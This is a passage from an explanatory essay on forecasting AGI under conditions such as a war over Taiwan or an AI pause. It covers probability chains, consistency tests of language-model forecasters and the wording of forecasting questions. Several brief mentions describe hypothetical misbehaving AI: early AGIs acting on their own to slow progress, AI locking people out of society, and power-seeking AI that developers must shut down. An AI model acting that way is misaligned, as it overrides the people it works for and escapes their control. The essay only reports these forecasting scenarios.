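The trigger would also distort the evaluators' record. If a high forecast leads to a pause, the release never happens and the agency has to annul the forecast. The agency could score only forecasts too low to trigger a pause, and could not use disasters to check whether the high forecasts were justified. Abaluck would therefore test the evaluators on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark results and minor security failures. Good scores on those would show that an evaluator understands the labs, but the agency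 would still have to assume that the skill carries over to unprecedented disasters.

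## Analysts' chains of conditional probabilities

An analyst can build a ban and a war into an AGI forecast without a panel or a market. The method is to list everything that has to happen before AGI arrives, including the disasters the world has to avoid. The analyst then estimates the chance of each item on the supposition that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. For three events,

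P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The formula is exact however closely the events are linked, provided that each factor really is conditional on the ones before it.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They entered it in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI and had come fourth in a conditional forecasting contest on SciCast. They set a high standard for AGI, which had to do nearly all valuable work for no more than a person would cost, about $25 an hour, and be deployed by companies at scale.

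| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
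| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The probabilities of avoiding the five derailments multiply to 37.7%. Including them cuts the forecast by 62%, from 1.06% to 0.40%. The drop is only two thirds of a percentage point because the technical steps have already removed almost 99% of the probability. Someone who was certain that the technical steps would succeed would get a forecast of 37.7% from the same derailment estimates, and it would depend entirely on regulation, war and the other shocks.

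Some of the derailment estimates have more support than others. The figures for regulation and AI-caused delay (early AGIs advising people to slow down or acting to slow progress themselves) are guesses. For depressions, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from one severe slump in 200 years of American history, which gives about a 10% chance over 20 years, and assumed that half of such slumps would delay AGI past the deadline.

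Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the most evidence for the war step. Six superforecasters had put the chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan at 14% over five years, which becomes 36% over 15 years if the risk stays constant. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline, which together give a 30% chance of derailment.

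A delay of a few years counts as failure here because they expected AGI, if it came by 2043, to come near the end of the period. When they applied the same steps to 2100, they got a total probability of 41%. The derailment steps then removed only 28% of the remaining probability, since the world would have decades to recover from a war or repeal a ban. The 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war is therefore the chance that war doesn't delay AGI past 2043, and it doesn't give the length of the delay.

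### Estimates for a world on track for AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chances of war and regulation above their ordinary levels, arguing that a world on track for AGI would be more dangerous. Russia, for example, might see an American AGI as a threat to its exports, military power and standing, and lash out. People who feared for their jobs would press governments to regulate. Engineered pandemics would also become more likely, though natural ones would do less harm.

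The analysts' adjustment for war puts the combined chance of an invasion of Taiwan or a global war at 40%, which adds at most ten percentage points. Before the adjustment, they leaned towards a chance of roughly 30% for an invasion of Taiwan and 10% for a global war. The combined chance would then be 30% if every global war included an invasion of Taiwan, and 40% if the two never coincided.

Using the unconditional chance of severe war, 30%, instead of the conditional one changes the result little. The probability of avoiding derailment by war rises from 70% to 77.5%, and the overall probability rises from 0.40% to 0.44%. The essay gives no such figure for regulation, but if the unconditional chance of avoiding derailment by regulation were 90%, using it instead of 70% would raise the overall probability from 0.40% to 0.51%.

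The same mistake on a technical step would lower the total. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a huge expansion of chip and power production was much less likely in a world without promising AGI to pay for it. If the unconditional chance of that expansion were 10%, using that figure instead of 46% would cut the total to 0.09%. An analyst who treated every step as independent would make errors in both directions, and these would cancel out only by chance.

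These numbers can also be used to compare forecasts conditional on war and on no war. Multiplying the steps other than war gives 0.57%, the share of worlds that would reach AGI in time if no war delayed it. If severe war has a 40% chance in those worlds and a 30% chance in all others, then P(AGI | war) is 0.19% and P(AGI | no war) is 0.49%, so war appears to cut the chance of AGI by about 60%. But the chance would be 0.57% if war were prevented in every world and 0.14% if war were imposed on every world, so the true cut is 75%. The conditional forecasts understate the effect because war, like the pause in Ana's forecasts, is more common in worlds where AI is advancing fast. The chain avoids this problem because its authors estimated the effect of a war directly, as a 75% chance of a long enough delay.

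### Objections to long chains

Multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps gives a small number, and small errors in the same direction compound. If the right figure for each step is 80%, the product is 10.7%, but an analyst who cautiously says 70% each time gets 2.8%. Adding ten percentage points to every estimate in the essay, with each capped at 100%, raises the combined probability from 0.4% to 2.3%.

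Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves discuss Nate Silver's 2015 forecast, in which he gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by imagining six stages with an even chance of failure at each. Silver did not properly condition the later probabilities on success at the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth should be better than even.

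Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did adjust their factors, and that their 41% for 2100 shows the method can produce a high number. They also invite readers to try other values. Doubling all the technical estimates, up to a limit of 100%, and removing the regulation and AI-delay steps still gives only 14%, so no single estimate is responsible for the low total. The estimates could still share a pessimistic bias. The 2100 forecast is a weak test for this, because most of its factors are at least 90% and leave little room for such a bias.

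Readers of the essay thought some of its estimates didn't fully account for the success of earlier steps. If the world had massively expanded chip production, as the fifth step requires, many of the new factories would probably be outside Taiwan, and an invasion would do less damage. Sanders accepted that the war estimate might be too high for this reason. Readers also objected that heavy regulation would slow the technical steps. If those steps have all succeeded by 2043, heavy regulation probably never happened, so the chance of avoiding it should be well above 70%.

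Sanders answered that the technical steps need not have happened already. The derailment steps apply to a world that would reach AGI in time if nothing derailed it. That makes the multiplication valid, but nobody can observe whether a world that had a war would have reached AGI without it, so nobody could score the 70%, even in 2043.

The chain also leaves out events that could bring AGI sooner. In the essay a war can only delay AGI or leave it unaffected, yet a government at war might pay for a crash programme. One reader suggested adding the chance that some extreme event puts a world on track that would otherwise have missed the deadline:

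P(AGI) = P(on track) × P(not derailed) + P(off track) × P(put on track)

With the essay's numbers, the first product is 1.06% × 37.7%, or 0.40%. But 98.94% of worlds are off track, and if an extreme event still led to the forecast outcome in 1% of those, the total would rise to about 1.4%, more than three times the published figure. Sanders agreed that including such scenarios would produce much higher numbers.

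For a forecaster who starts from a very low probability, a small chance of acceleration therefore matters more than a large chance of delay. War is a less clear case, because it would disrupt the supply of chips just when a crash programme needed them. Another reader thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the invasion began by about 2030. Traders on Manifold gave a similar chance, 18%, that a war would shorten AI timelines.

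### What AI progress since 2023 has changed

Progress in AI has made the first two steps look much more likely than the estimates of 60% and 40%. The best models now complete software tasks that take people hours. In 2023 critics were already arguing that language models learn faster than people do. Sanders replied that self-driving cars were taking longer to learn to drive than teenagers, an objection that is still reasonable for skills that require practice in the physical world.

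The next table keeps the essay's derailment estimates and treats more and more of the technical steps as certain.

| Steps treated as certain | Chance of AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Algorithms and fast learning | 1.7% |
| Those two and running costs | 10% |
| Those three and robots | 17% |
| All five technical steps | 38% |

Better software alone therefore leaves the total below 2%. The crucial estimate is the 16% for running costs, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based on the human brain. They put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and thought computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. An AGI would then have to run on roughly a thousandth of the brain's computation to cost less than $25 an hour.

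AI already does some kinds of work for far less than that cost. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave 1,590 short probability questions to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for a total of $4. A person earning $25 an hour and taking a minute over each question would have cost more than $660. This task suits a language model, and the step requires similar savings across nearly all work, but 16% now looks too low. Progress in software is weaker evidence about robots, chip factories and power stations, which take years to build.

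As the technical steps become more likely, the forecast depends more on the derailment steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimate of derailment risk substantially, because a war or depression would have less time to intervene. Forecasters who update only the technical steps would therefore overstate how much war is likely to matter.

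### Dividing the problem differently

Putting your own numbers into someone else's chain is useful only if the chain divides the problem in a way that makes sense to you. Molly argues that people often disagree because they think in different "primitives", the basic concepts from which they build their picture of the world. In her example, Arjun sees two questions about how governments would handle two crises as nearly the same, because he thinks both depend on whether institutions are competent. Bernice thinks each response has its own causes, so she needs both questions.

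People could disagree in the same way about the essay's steps for regulation and war. Someone might think both depend on a single thing, such as whether the United States and China come to see AI as a threat to national survival. If the two derailments always happened together, the chance of avoiding both would be 70%, not 70% × 70% = 49%, and the essay's total would be 0.57%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this by telling readers to keep the least likely of any steps that succeed or fail together and set the rest to 100%. But a reader who did so would be answering different questions from theirs.

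Forecasters who are given the same condition can also disagree without knowing it. Suppose Arjun thinks AI progress depends mainly on computing power and Bernice thinks it depends mainly on new ideas. When asked about "a pause", Arjun imagines a limit on large training runs and Bernice imagines a halt to research. Both forecast that a pause would halve the chance of AGI by 2032, so they seem to agree. Their forecasts would differ if they were asked about a limit on training runs that left research alone, but neither has a reason to propose that question until they see the other's reasoning.

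Molly suggests that each person build a tree and then forecast on the other's. They could then find out whether they disagree about a probability, how much an event matters, or which events are connected. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of skeptics and concerned experts instead gave both sides the same list of questions, which made their answers easy to compare. But a list of single events can't show that one person regards two of them as the same event.

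The evidence that trees help is slight. Molly and a colleague tested part of the idea at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the people in a session wrote questions that might inform a difficult forecast, such as what share of married couples will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half judged the questions by making forecasts. On average, the judges found questions from a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 more informative than the ones people had written. The session did not test whether exchanging trees resolves disagreements.

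### Tests of coherence in people and AI systems

A chain is useful only if the person building it can judge conditional probabilities, and people make systematic mistakes with combinations of events. In the conjunction fallacy, they rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone, which it can never be. For example, a detailed story in which China blockades Taiwan and AI progress then stalls can seem more plausible than a blockade alone. Potash cites the theory of Zhu and colleagues that people make such errors because they judge a probability by calling a limited sample of cases to mind. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also often gave probabilities that could not all be true together.

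This gives some support to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who had expected an answer below 10% but not one as low as 0.4%. Their intuition about the overall probability may have been too high, as the conjunction fallacy would predict, or their estimates for the individual steps may have been too low. The mismatch can't show which, and they chose to trust the product of their estimates.

Researchers can test AI forecasters in much greater detail, because a model can answer thousands of related questions without access to its earlier answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) devised ten tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One uses a two-step version of the chain. A model that gives a pause a 20% chance, and AGI a 30% chance if there is a pause, should give "a pause and AGI" a 6% chance. Paleka and colleagues measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee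 by betting against the model's answers. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the two-step check on 41% of question sets from forecasting platforms and 66% of those based on news articles. It failed the check based on the law of total probability on 47% and 45% of them, respectively.

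Models that made larger errors on the two-step check generally made less accurate forecasts. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The correlation between the errors and the Brier score was between 0.69 and 0.92, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. For errors on the law of total probability, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.77. The difference may arise because a forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies the law of total probability, since 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 50% = 50%, but fails the two-step check, which requires 0.5 × 50% = 25% for both events happening.

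Despite the correlation, making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve. Training a model for accuracy may make it more consistent, however. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts, and that its violations on these checks fell although the training did not target them.

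Models are much more consistent when they can see their earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether three models' forecasts on 30 sets of questions followed simple rules, such as that the chances of all possible results must add up to 100%. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced contradictions in more than half the sets. When they asked the questions in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in three of the 30 sets and Gemma 4 in one. They did not test conditional forecasts, but the result is a reason to ask a model for both conditional forecasts in a pair, and for the overall forecast, in the same chat.

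Repairing contradictions afterwards can also help. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a GPT-5.1 forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise all the answers together. Inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. A language model without special training removed all the contradictions when asked to reconcile the answers, but made the Brier score 4% worse. These tests did not include conditional questions either.

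In Potash's experiment, each of seven models read a short set of records, such as a fault inspection log. In separate calls, it then estimated the chance of some event, the chance of each possible hidden cause, and the chance of the event given each cause. The direct estimate of the event's chance differed from the one calculated from the other estimates by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The least consistent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had an average gap equivalent to about nine points for a probability near 50%.

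Potash's puzzles have known answers, so they can also be used to test whether breaking a problem into parts improves an estimate, and the result depended on the model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer was far from the one it built from parts, the one built from parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. For every model, a large gap between the two answers tended to go with a less accurate direct answer. An analyst with a chain for AGI could use such a gap as a warning by estimating the total probability directly before multiplying.

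On the few puzzles that asked for an interventional probability, the models almost always gave answers that matched their own adjustment for the confounder. The same calculation recovers the 20-point effect of a pause from Ana's beliefs. But the models had information that a forecaster thinking about a pause doesn't have, because Potash told them what the confounder was and gave them a table of counts.

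## How conditions and outcomes are defined and settled

People use resolution criteria, the written rules for a forecasting question, to decide whether the condition and the outcome happened and to settle the question as yes, no or annulled. If the rules describe a different event from the one a reader has in mind, even a perfect forecast will be about the wrong event.

### What counts as a war over Taiwan

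Metaculus' question about an invasion of Taiwan requires China to deploy at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule. Manifold uses this question to settle a market with more than 900 traders. A landing by 1,000 soldiers would meet the criterion even if they surrendered the next day. A naval blockade that stopped chips from leaving the island for months would not, and neither would missile strikes that destroyed the chip factories.

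A trader on the Manifold market asked whether a massive, successful blockade would count, and the market's creator referred them to Metaculus. Another trader complained that the uncertainty made it hard to work out a fair price. Whether a blockade counts matters because, in November 2025, 90 forecasters on Metaculus gave a full-scale blockade a 40% chance before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2035.

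The no-invasion branch includes worlds with a blockade but no invasion, so comparing it with the invasion branch understates a war's effect. Suppose there is a 15% chance of an invasion, a 25% chance of a blockade alone, and a 60% chance of neither. Suppose also that the chance of AGI by 2032 is 30% after an invasion or a blockade and 50% otherwise, with no confounders. The chance of AGI by 2032 if there is no invasion is then (25% × 30% + 60% × 50%) / 85%, or about 44%. The two conditional forecasts differ by 14 points, although an invasion lowers the chance by 20 points compared with peace.

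Other question writers define the condition differently. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* covers all three events in its title. Manifold's *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027* excludes blockades and cyber operations. Another Manifold market, about warning signs of an invasion, dates the invasion from when the first soldier sets foot on the main island, not counting covert infiltrators. A broad condition like RAND's keeps blockades out of the peaceful branch, but it groups a ten-day blockade with a war that destroys every chip factory.

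### What counts as a pause

Questions about pauses vary even more. A Metaculus question about a halt to large training runs would have resolved yes if OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had announced, before 2026, that it was pausing all runs above a certain size for safety reasons. A pause of any length would have counted.

By contrast, Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* requires binding limits on frontier AI before 2034. Either the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom must all adopt them, or a smaller coalition must commit to enforcing them against everyone else, with credible threats to escalate. The limits must have real enforcement, such as inspections or chip controls, and the market resolves No if the intention to enforce is unclear. Nine traders gave this a 23% chance.

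Many of the slowdowns proposed in late 2026 fall between these two definitions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but wants AI companies to slow down. He recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. It also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main reasons for the delay were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

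On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to go past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Earlier in November, nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits want a California court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

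In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) goes further than Amodei and argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

The table applies the wording of three existing questions to these proposals. It ignores deadlines because the first two questions covered only the period before 2026.

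| Event | One lab pauses its large training runs (Metaculus) | Three labs promise to constrain capabilities (Metaculus) | Enforced international moratorium (Manifold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | Arguable | No | No |
| Labs wait 14 to 90 days before using a new model for research | No | Arguable, if three labs make a joint statement | No |
| Labs agree on capability limits | Only if a lab halts its large runs at a limit | Yes, if three frontier labs make a joint statement | No, if the limits are voluntary |
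| A US court halts development | Arguable, since a lab might cite the court and not safety | No | No |
| Governments agree on an international slowdown | Only if a lab announces a pause for safety reasons | No | Yes, if the limits are strict and enforced |

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.1% chance to an event described as "pausing all training runs above a certain size". About a year later, one large run was postponed, which arguably fits that description. If the question had stayed open for another year, someone would have had to decide whether the postponement counted.

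These events would affect AGI dates very differently. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, a rival might reach AGI first, and Anthropic's delay would not change the rival's date.

The waiting periods would do more if every company adopted them. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and optimistically supposes that a self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

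A condition that covers all these events combines different effects on when AGI arrives. Suppose nine in ten of the pauses that would satisfy a question are brief pauses by a single lab, which delay AGI by an average of one month, and the tenth is part of a treaty that delays it by five years. The average delay is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.9 months, which is far from the delay caused by either kind of pause. If news from a summit doubles the treaty's share to two in ten, the average rises to 12.8 months, even though the expected delay from each kind of pause is unchanged.

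A better condition would specify who stops, what they stop doing, for how long and who enforces it. One example is a US law that bans training runs above a stated size for at least a year, starting in 2028. But each added requirement makes the condition less likely to be met, which gives traders and forecasters less reason to work out the answer.

### What counts as AGI

Outcomes pose the same difficulty. Metaculus has two widely used definitions of AGI, each a list of tests that a single system must pass.

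| Type of test | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test, with images and audio, against judges trying to unmask it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, and match the top quarter of students in SAT mathematics | Average 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
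| Practical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model Ferrari |
| Programming | None | Solve 90% of interview-level problems at the first attempt |

(A Winograd schema is a sentence in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to.)

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarizes a post by Ethan Mollick, who counted three of the weaker definition's four tests as passed by February 2026, leaving only the Atari game. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, but the question requires one system to pass all four. Today's best models could probably pass those three tests, but the rules also allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which would be hard to show for a model trained on much of the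 public web.

AI also looks close to passing the Atari test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that, in one setup, the model used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the typical person who completed them. Yet the question was still open in late October 2026, and the median forecast date was about ten months away. Some of that time may be spent waiting for somebody to run the right test.

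Models that solve research-level mathematics and lead on software engineering should have little trouble with the stronger definition's exam questions and programming problems. The robot task and the two-hour conversation are harder. A judge could also identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse, so the date the definition is met may depend partly on company policy.

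When a definition of AGI requires passing several tests, AGI arrives when AI passes the last one. Suppose AI would pass the conversation, exam and programming tests in 2028 and the robot test in 2031. A pause on training large language models delays the first three to 2030 but doesn't slow down robotics. AGI arrives in 2031 with or without the pause, so the two conditional forecasts show no effect, even though the pause delays most of what people fear or hope for from AGI. If AI would instead pass the robot test first, the same pause could delay the AGI date by the full two years.

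A ban or a war could also delay the announcement of AGI without delaying AGI. The stronger question on Metaculus can settle through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses. In each case, the date is when somebody first publicly describes the system and its abilities. A company that had broken a ban or a government at war would have strong reason to keep its system secret. Such secrecy would make forecasts conditional on a ban or a war later.

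### Precise rules and the events people care about

Forecasting questions often can't be both easy to settle and about something people care about. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this a trade-off between rigor and relevance. They recommend asking some questions that are easy to settle but of doubtful importance, and some that are clearly important but hard to settle.

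FRI wrote compound questions, such as the one about AI systems locking people out of society. Under the thresholds set by McCaslin and colleagues, AI systems that limit internet access for 11% of a country's population for three months would count, but a two-year restriction on 9% would not. The question about developers shutting down a power-seeking AI has a $5 million cost threshold and lists seven kinds of behaviour, from acquiring significant resources to hacking. Each added clause covers another version of the event that worries people, but makes it harder to tell from a "yes" which version happened.

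When no good test exists, question writers often rely on experts. FRI's question about aligned AGI depends partly on expert surveys, so a forecaster has to predict what experts will think in 2070, and those experts may be wrong. LEAP's AGI question likewise depends on what its panel will agree on. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would resolve Yes only if "industry experts" agreed. One reader wanted to bet but refused because of that clause, saying such experts are biased.

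People can have trouble settling even the questions they write themselves. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits its author's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the prediction seemed clearly wrong, but checking it showed the case was more ambiguous.

Ambiguous criteria cause disputes when money is at stake. In January 2026, the United States bombed Venezuela, seized President Maduro and announced that it would run the country. Polymarket had a market on whether the United States would invade that defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". According to Astral Codex Ten, the market resolved No because the United States didn't quite seem to be trying to control territory, which annoyed traders who had bet on Yes. The Metaculus criterion for Taiwan also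 depends on the purpose of an operation. If China landed 1,000 soldiers to seize a port and force concessions, forecasters could disagree about whether it meant to rule the island.

Precise rules can also fail, because following them exactly can produce the wrong result. Kalshi had a market on how many people watched the Oscars, to be settled by the first figures from a major news source. The New York Times published a preliminary number within minutes and a higher, correct one the next day. Kalshi settled the market on the first number, so traders who had forecast the audience correctly lost.

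Naming an exact source also gives people a reason to tamper with it. Another Polymarket question, on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance that had not happened, and Polymarket resolved the market Yes. The institute said the edit was unapproved and dismissed a staff member. Astral Codex Ten mentions a proposal to have language models write the rules, since they can list unusual cases at length, but doubts that anyone can foresee every situation.

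### Extinction and other distant outcomes

Forecasters have little reason to think hard about a question that won't be settled for many decades, however well it is written. A prize of $100 in 2100 is worth about $6 today at 4% interest, and many of today's forecasters will not live to collect it.

Extinction questions have a worse problem, because forecasters receive a score only if humanity survives. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has a 20% chance. If she forecasts 20% and humanity survives, her Baseline score is +68. If she forecasts 1% instead, it is +99. If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to give her the large negative score that would normally punish the 1% forecast. The best forecast for someone who cares only about points is therefore as close to zero as the site allows, whatever they believe. Traders have the same incentive, since nobody would be alive to collect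 the winnings from a bet on extinction.

Forecasters still have an incentive to be honest when a branch is annulled because its condition wasn't met. But forecasts of extinction can be scored only if humanity survives. Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction five years after AGI, which may be what they believe, but the scoring gives no reason to think so.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

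Reciprocal scoring is one way to reward people for forecasts that nobody can check. The organizer randomly assigns skilled forecasters to two teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's forecasts. The organizer can compare each prediction with the actual median within days, even if the outcome is decades away.

The method depends on what each team expects the other to do. If each team expects the other to study the question carefully and report its best guess, the best way to match that guess is to study the question carefully too. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because nobody can earn more by changing only their own answer. But there are other equilibria. If both teams answered 50% to everything, each would predict the other perfectly, and no one would gain by working harder. Karger and colleagues therefore want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing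 impractical or unattractive.

For questions about pauses, reciprocal scoring has two further advantages. The organizer can score forecasts for both cases, with and without a pause, so a forecast about an unlikely pause can earn as many points as one about a likely pause. The organizer can also ask how many months a pause would delay AGI if someone imposed it from outside. Nobody will ever observe the answer, but the organizer can still score each team on how well it predicts the other team's answer.

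The main evidence for the method comes from a 2021 study that Karger and colleagues cite. It found that reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy scores are highly correlated, at least in the short run. Karger and colleagues recommend checking this continually by "shadowing", in which forecasters predict both the event and the other team's forecast of it. Once the outcome is known, the organizer can see whether the people who predicted the other team's forecast well also predicted the event well. Such checks cover only questions that settle soon, so they can't show that the method works for the effect of a pause on AGI in the 2040s.

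The weakness is that forecasters earn points by agreeing with one another. If one forecaster finds a good reason to think a pause would delay AGI by four years, while everyone else expects one year, she will score best by answering one year unless she thinks the other team has found the same reason. Two teams can also share a bias. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than AI experts have, and two teams of them would have rewarded each other for doing so.

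Polymarket's method for settling disputes shows how badly such incentives can fail. Owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the result, and those on the losing side forfeit some of their currency to the winners, so each voter tries to predict the majority. The true answer is usually the obvious choice. But in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States, people who had bet on Yes waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few voters were paying attention, then pushed the vote towards Yes. An employee recommended No with two minutes left, saw that it was too late and switched to Yes. The final vote was 99% Yes, although no deal had been made. A panel of selected forecasters on separate teams would be harder to manipulate because they would have no bets on the answer, but they too would be trying to predict each other's opinions.

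### Nearer outcomes

Researchers can also replace the distant outcome with nearer ones that should correlate with it. Karger and colleagues suggest using clusters of early signs. In 2015, experts nominated three signs for a scenario in which AI greatly disrupts white-collar work by about 2040. The signs had to be closely related to the scenario but not to each other, because a sign that always agreed with another would add no information.

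For a pause, the nearer outcome might be whether AI can complete month-long software projects by the end of 2029. Suppose forecasters give this a 40% chance with a pause in 2028 and a 70% chance without one. They also give AGI by 2032 a 60% chance if that happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The chance of AGI is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30% with a pause and 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45% without one. At the end of 2029, the organizer can score the 40% forecast if there was a pause in 2028, or the 70% forecast if there wasn't.

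The calculation assumes that hitting or missing the software milestone implies the same chance of AGI by 2032 in both branches. But during a pause on large training runs, companies might keep improving their methods and buying chips, then catch up quickly once it ended. If AI missed the milestone because of a pause, the chance of AGI by 2032 might be 25% instead of 10%. The forecast with a pause would then be 39%, and the apparent effect would shrink from 15 points to 6. Forecasts about a war could have a similar problem if the nearer outcome were the number of AI chips sold, since a shortage might push companies to develop software that needs fewer chips. Measuring progress a year or two after the pause or war ended would capture some of this recovery, but forecasters would have to wait longer for their scores.
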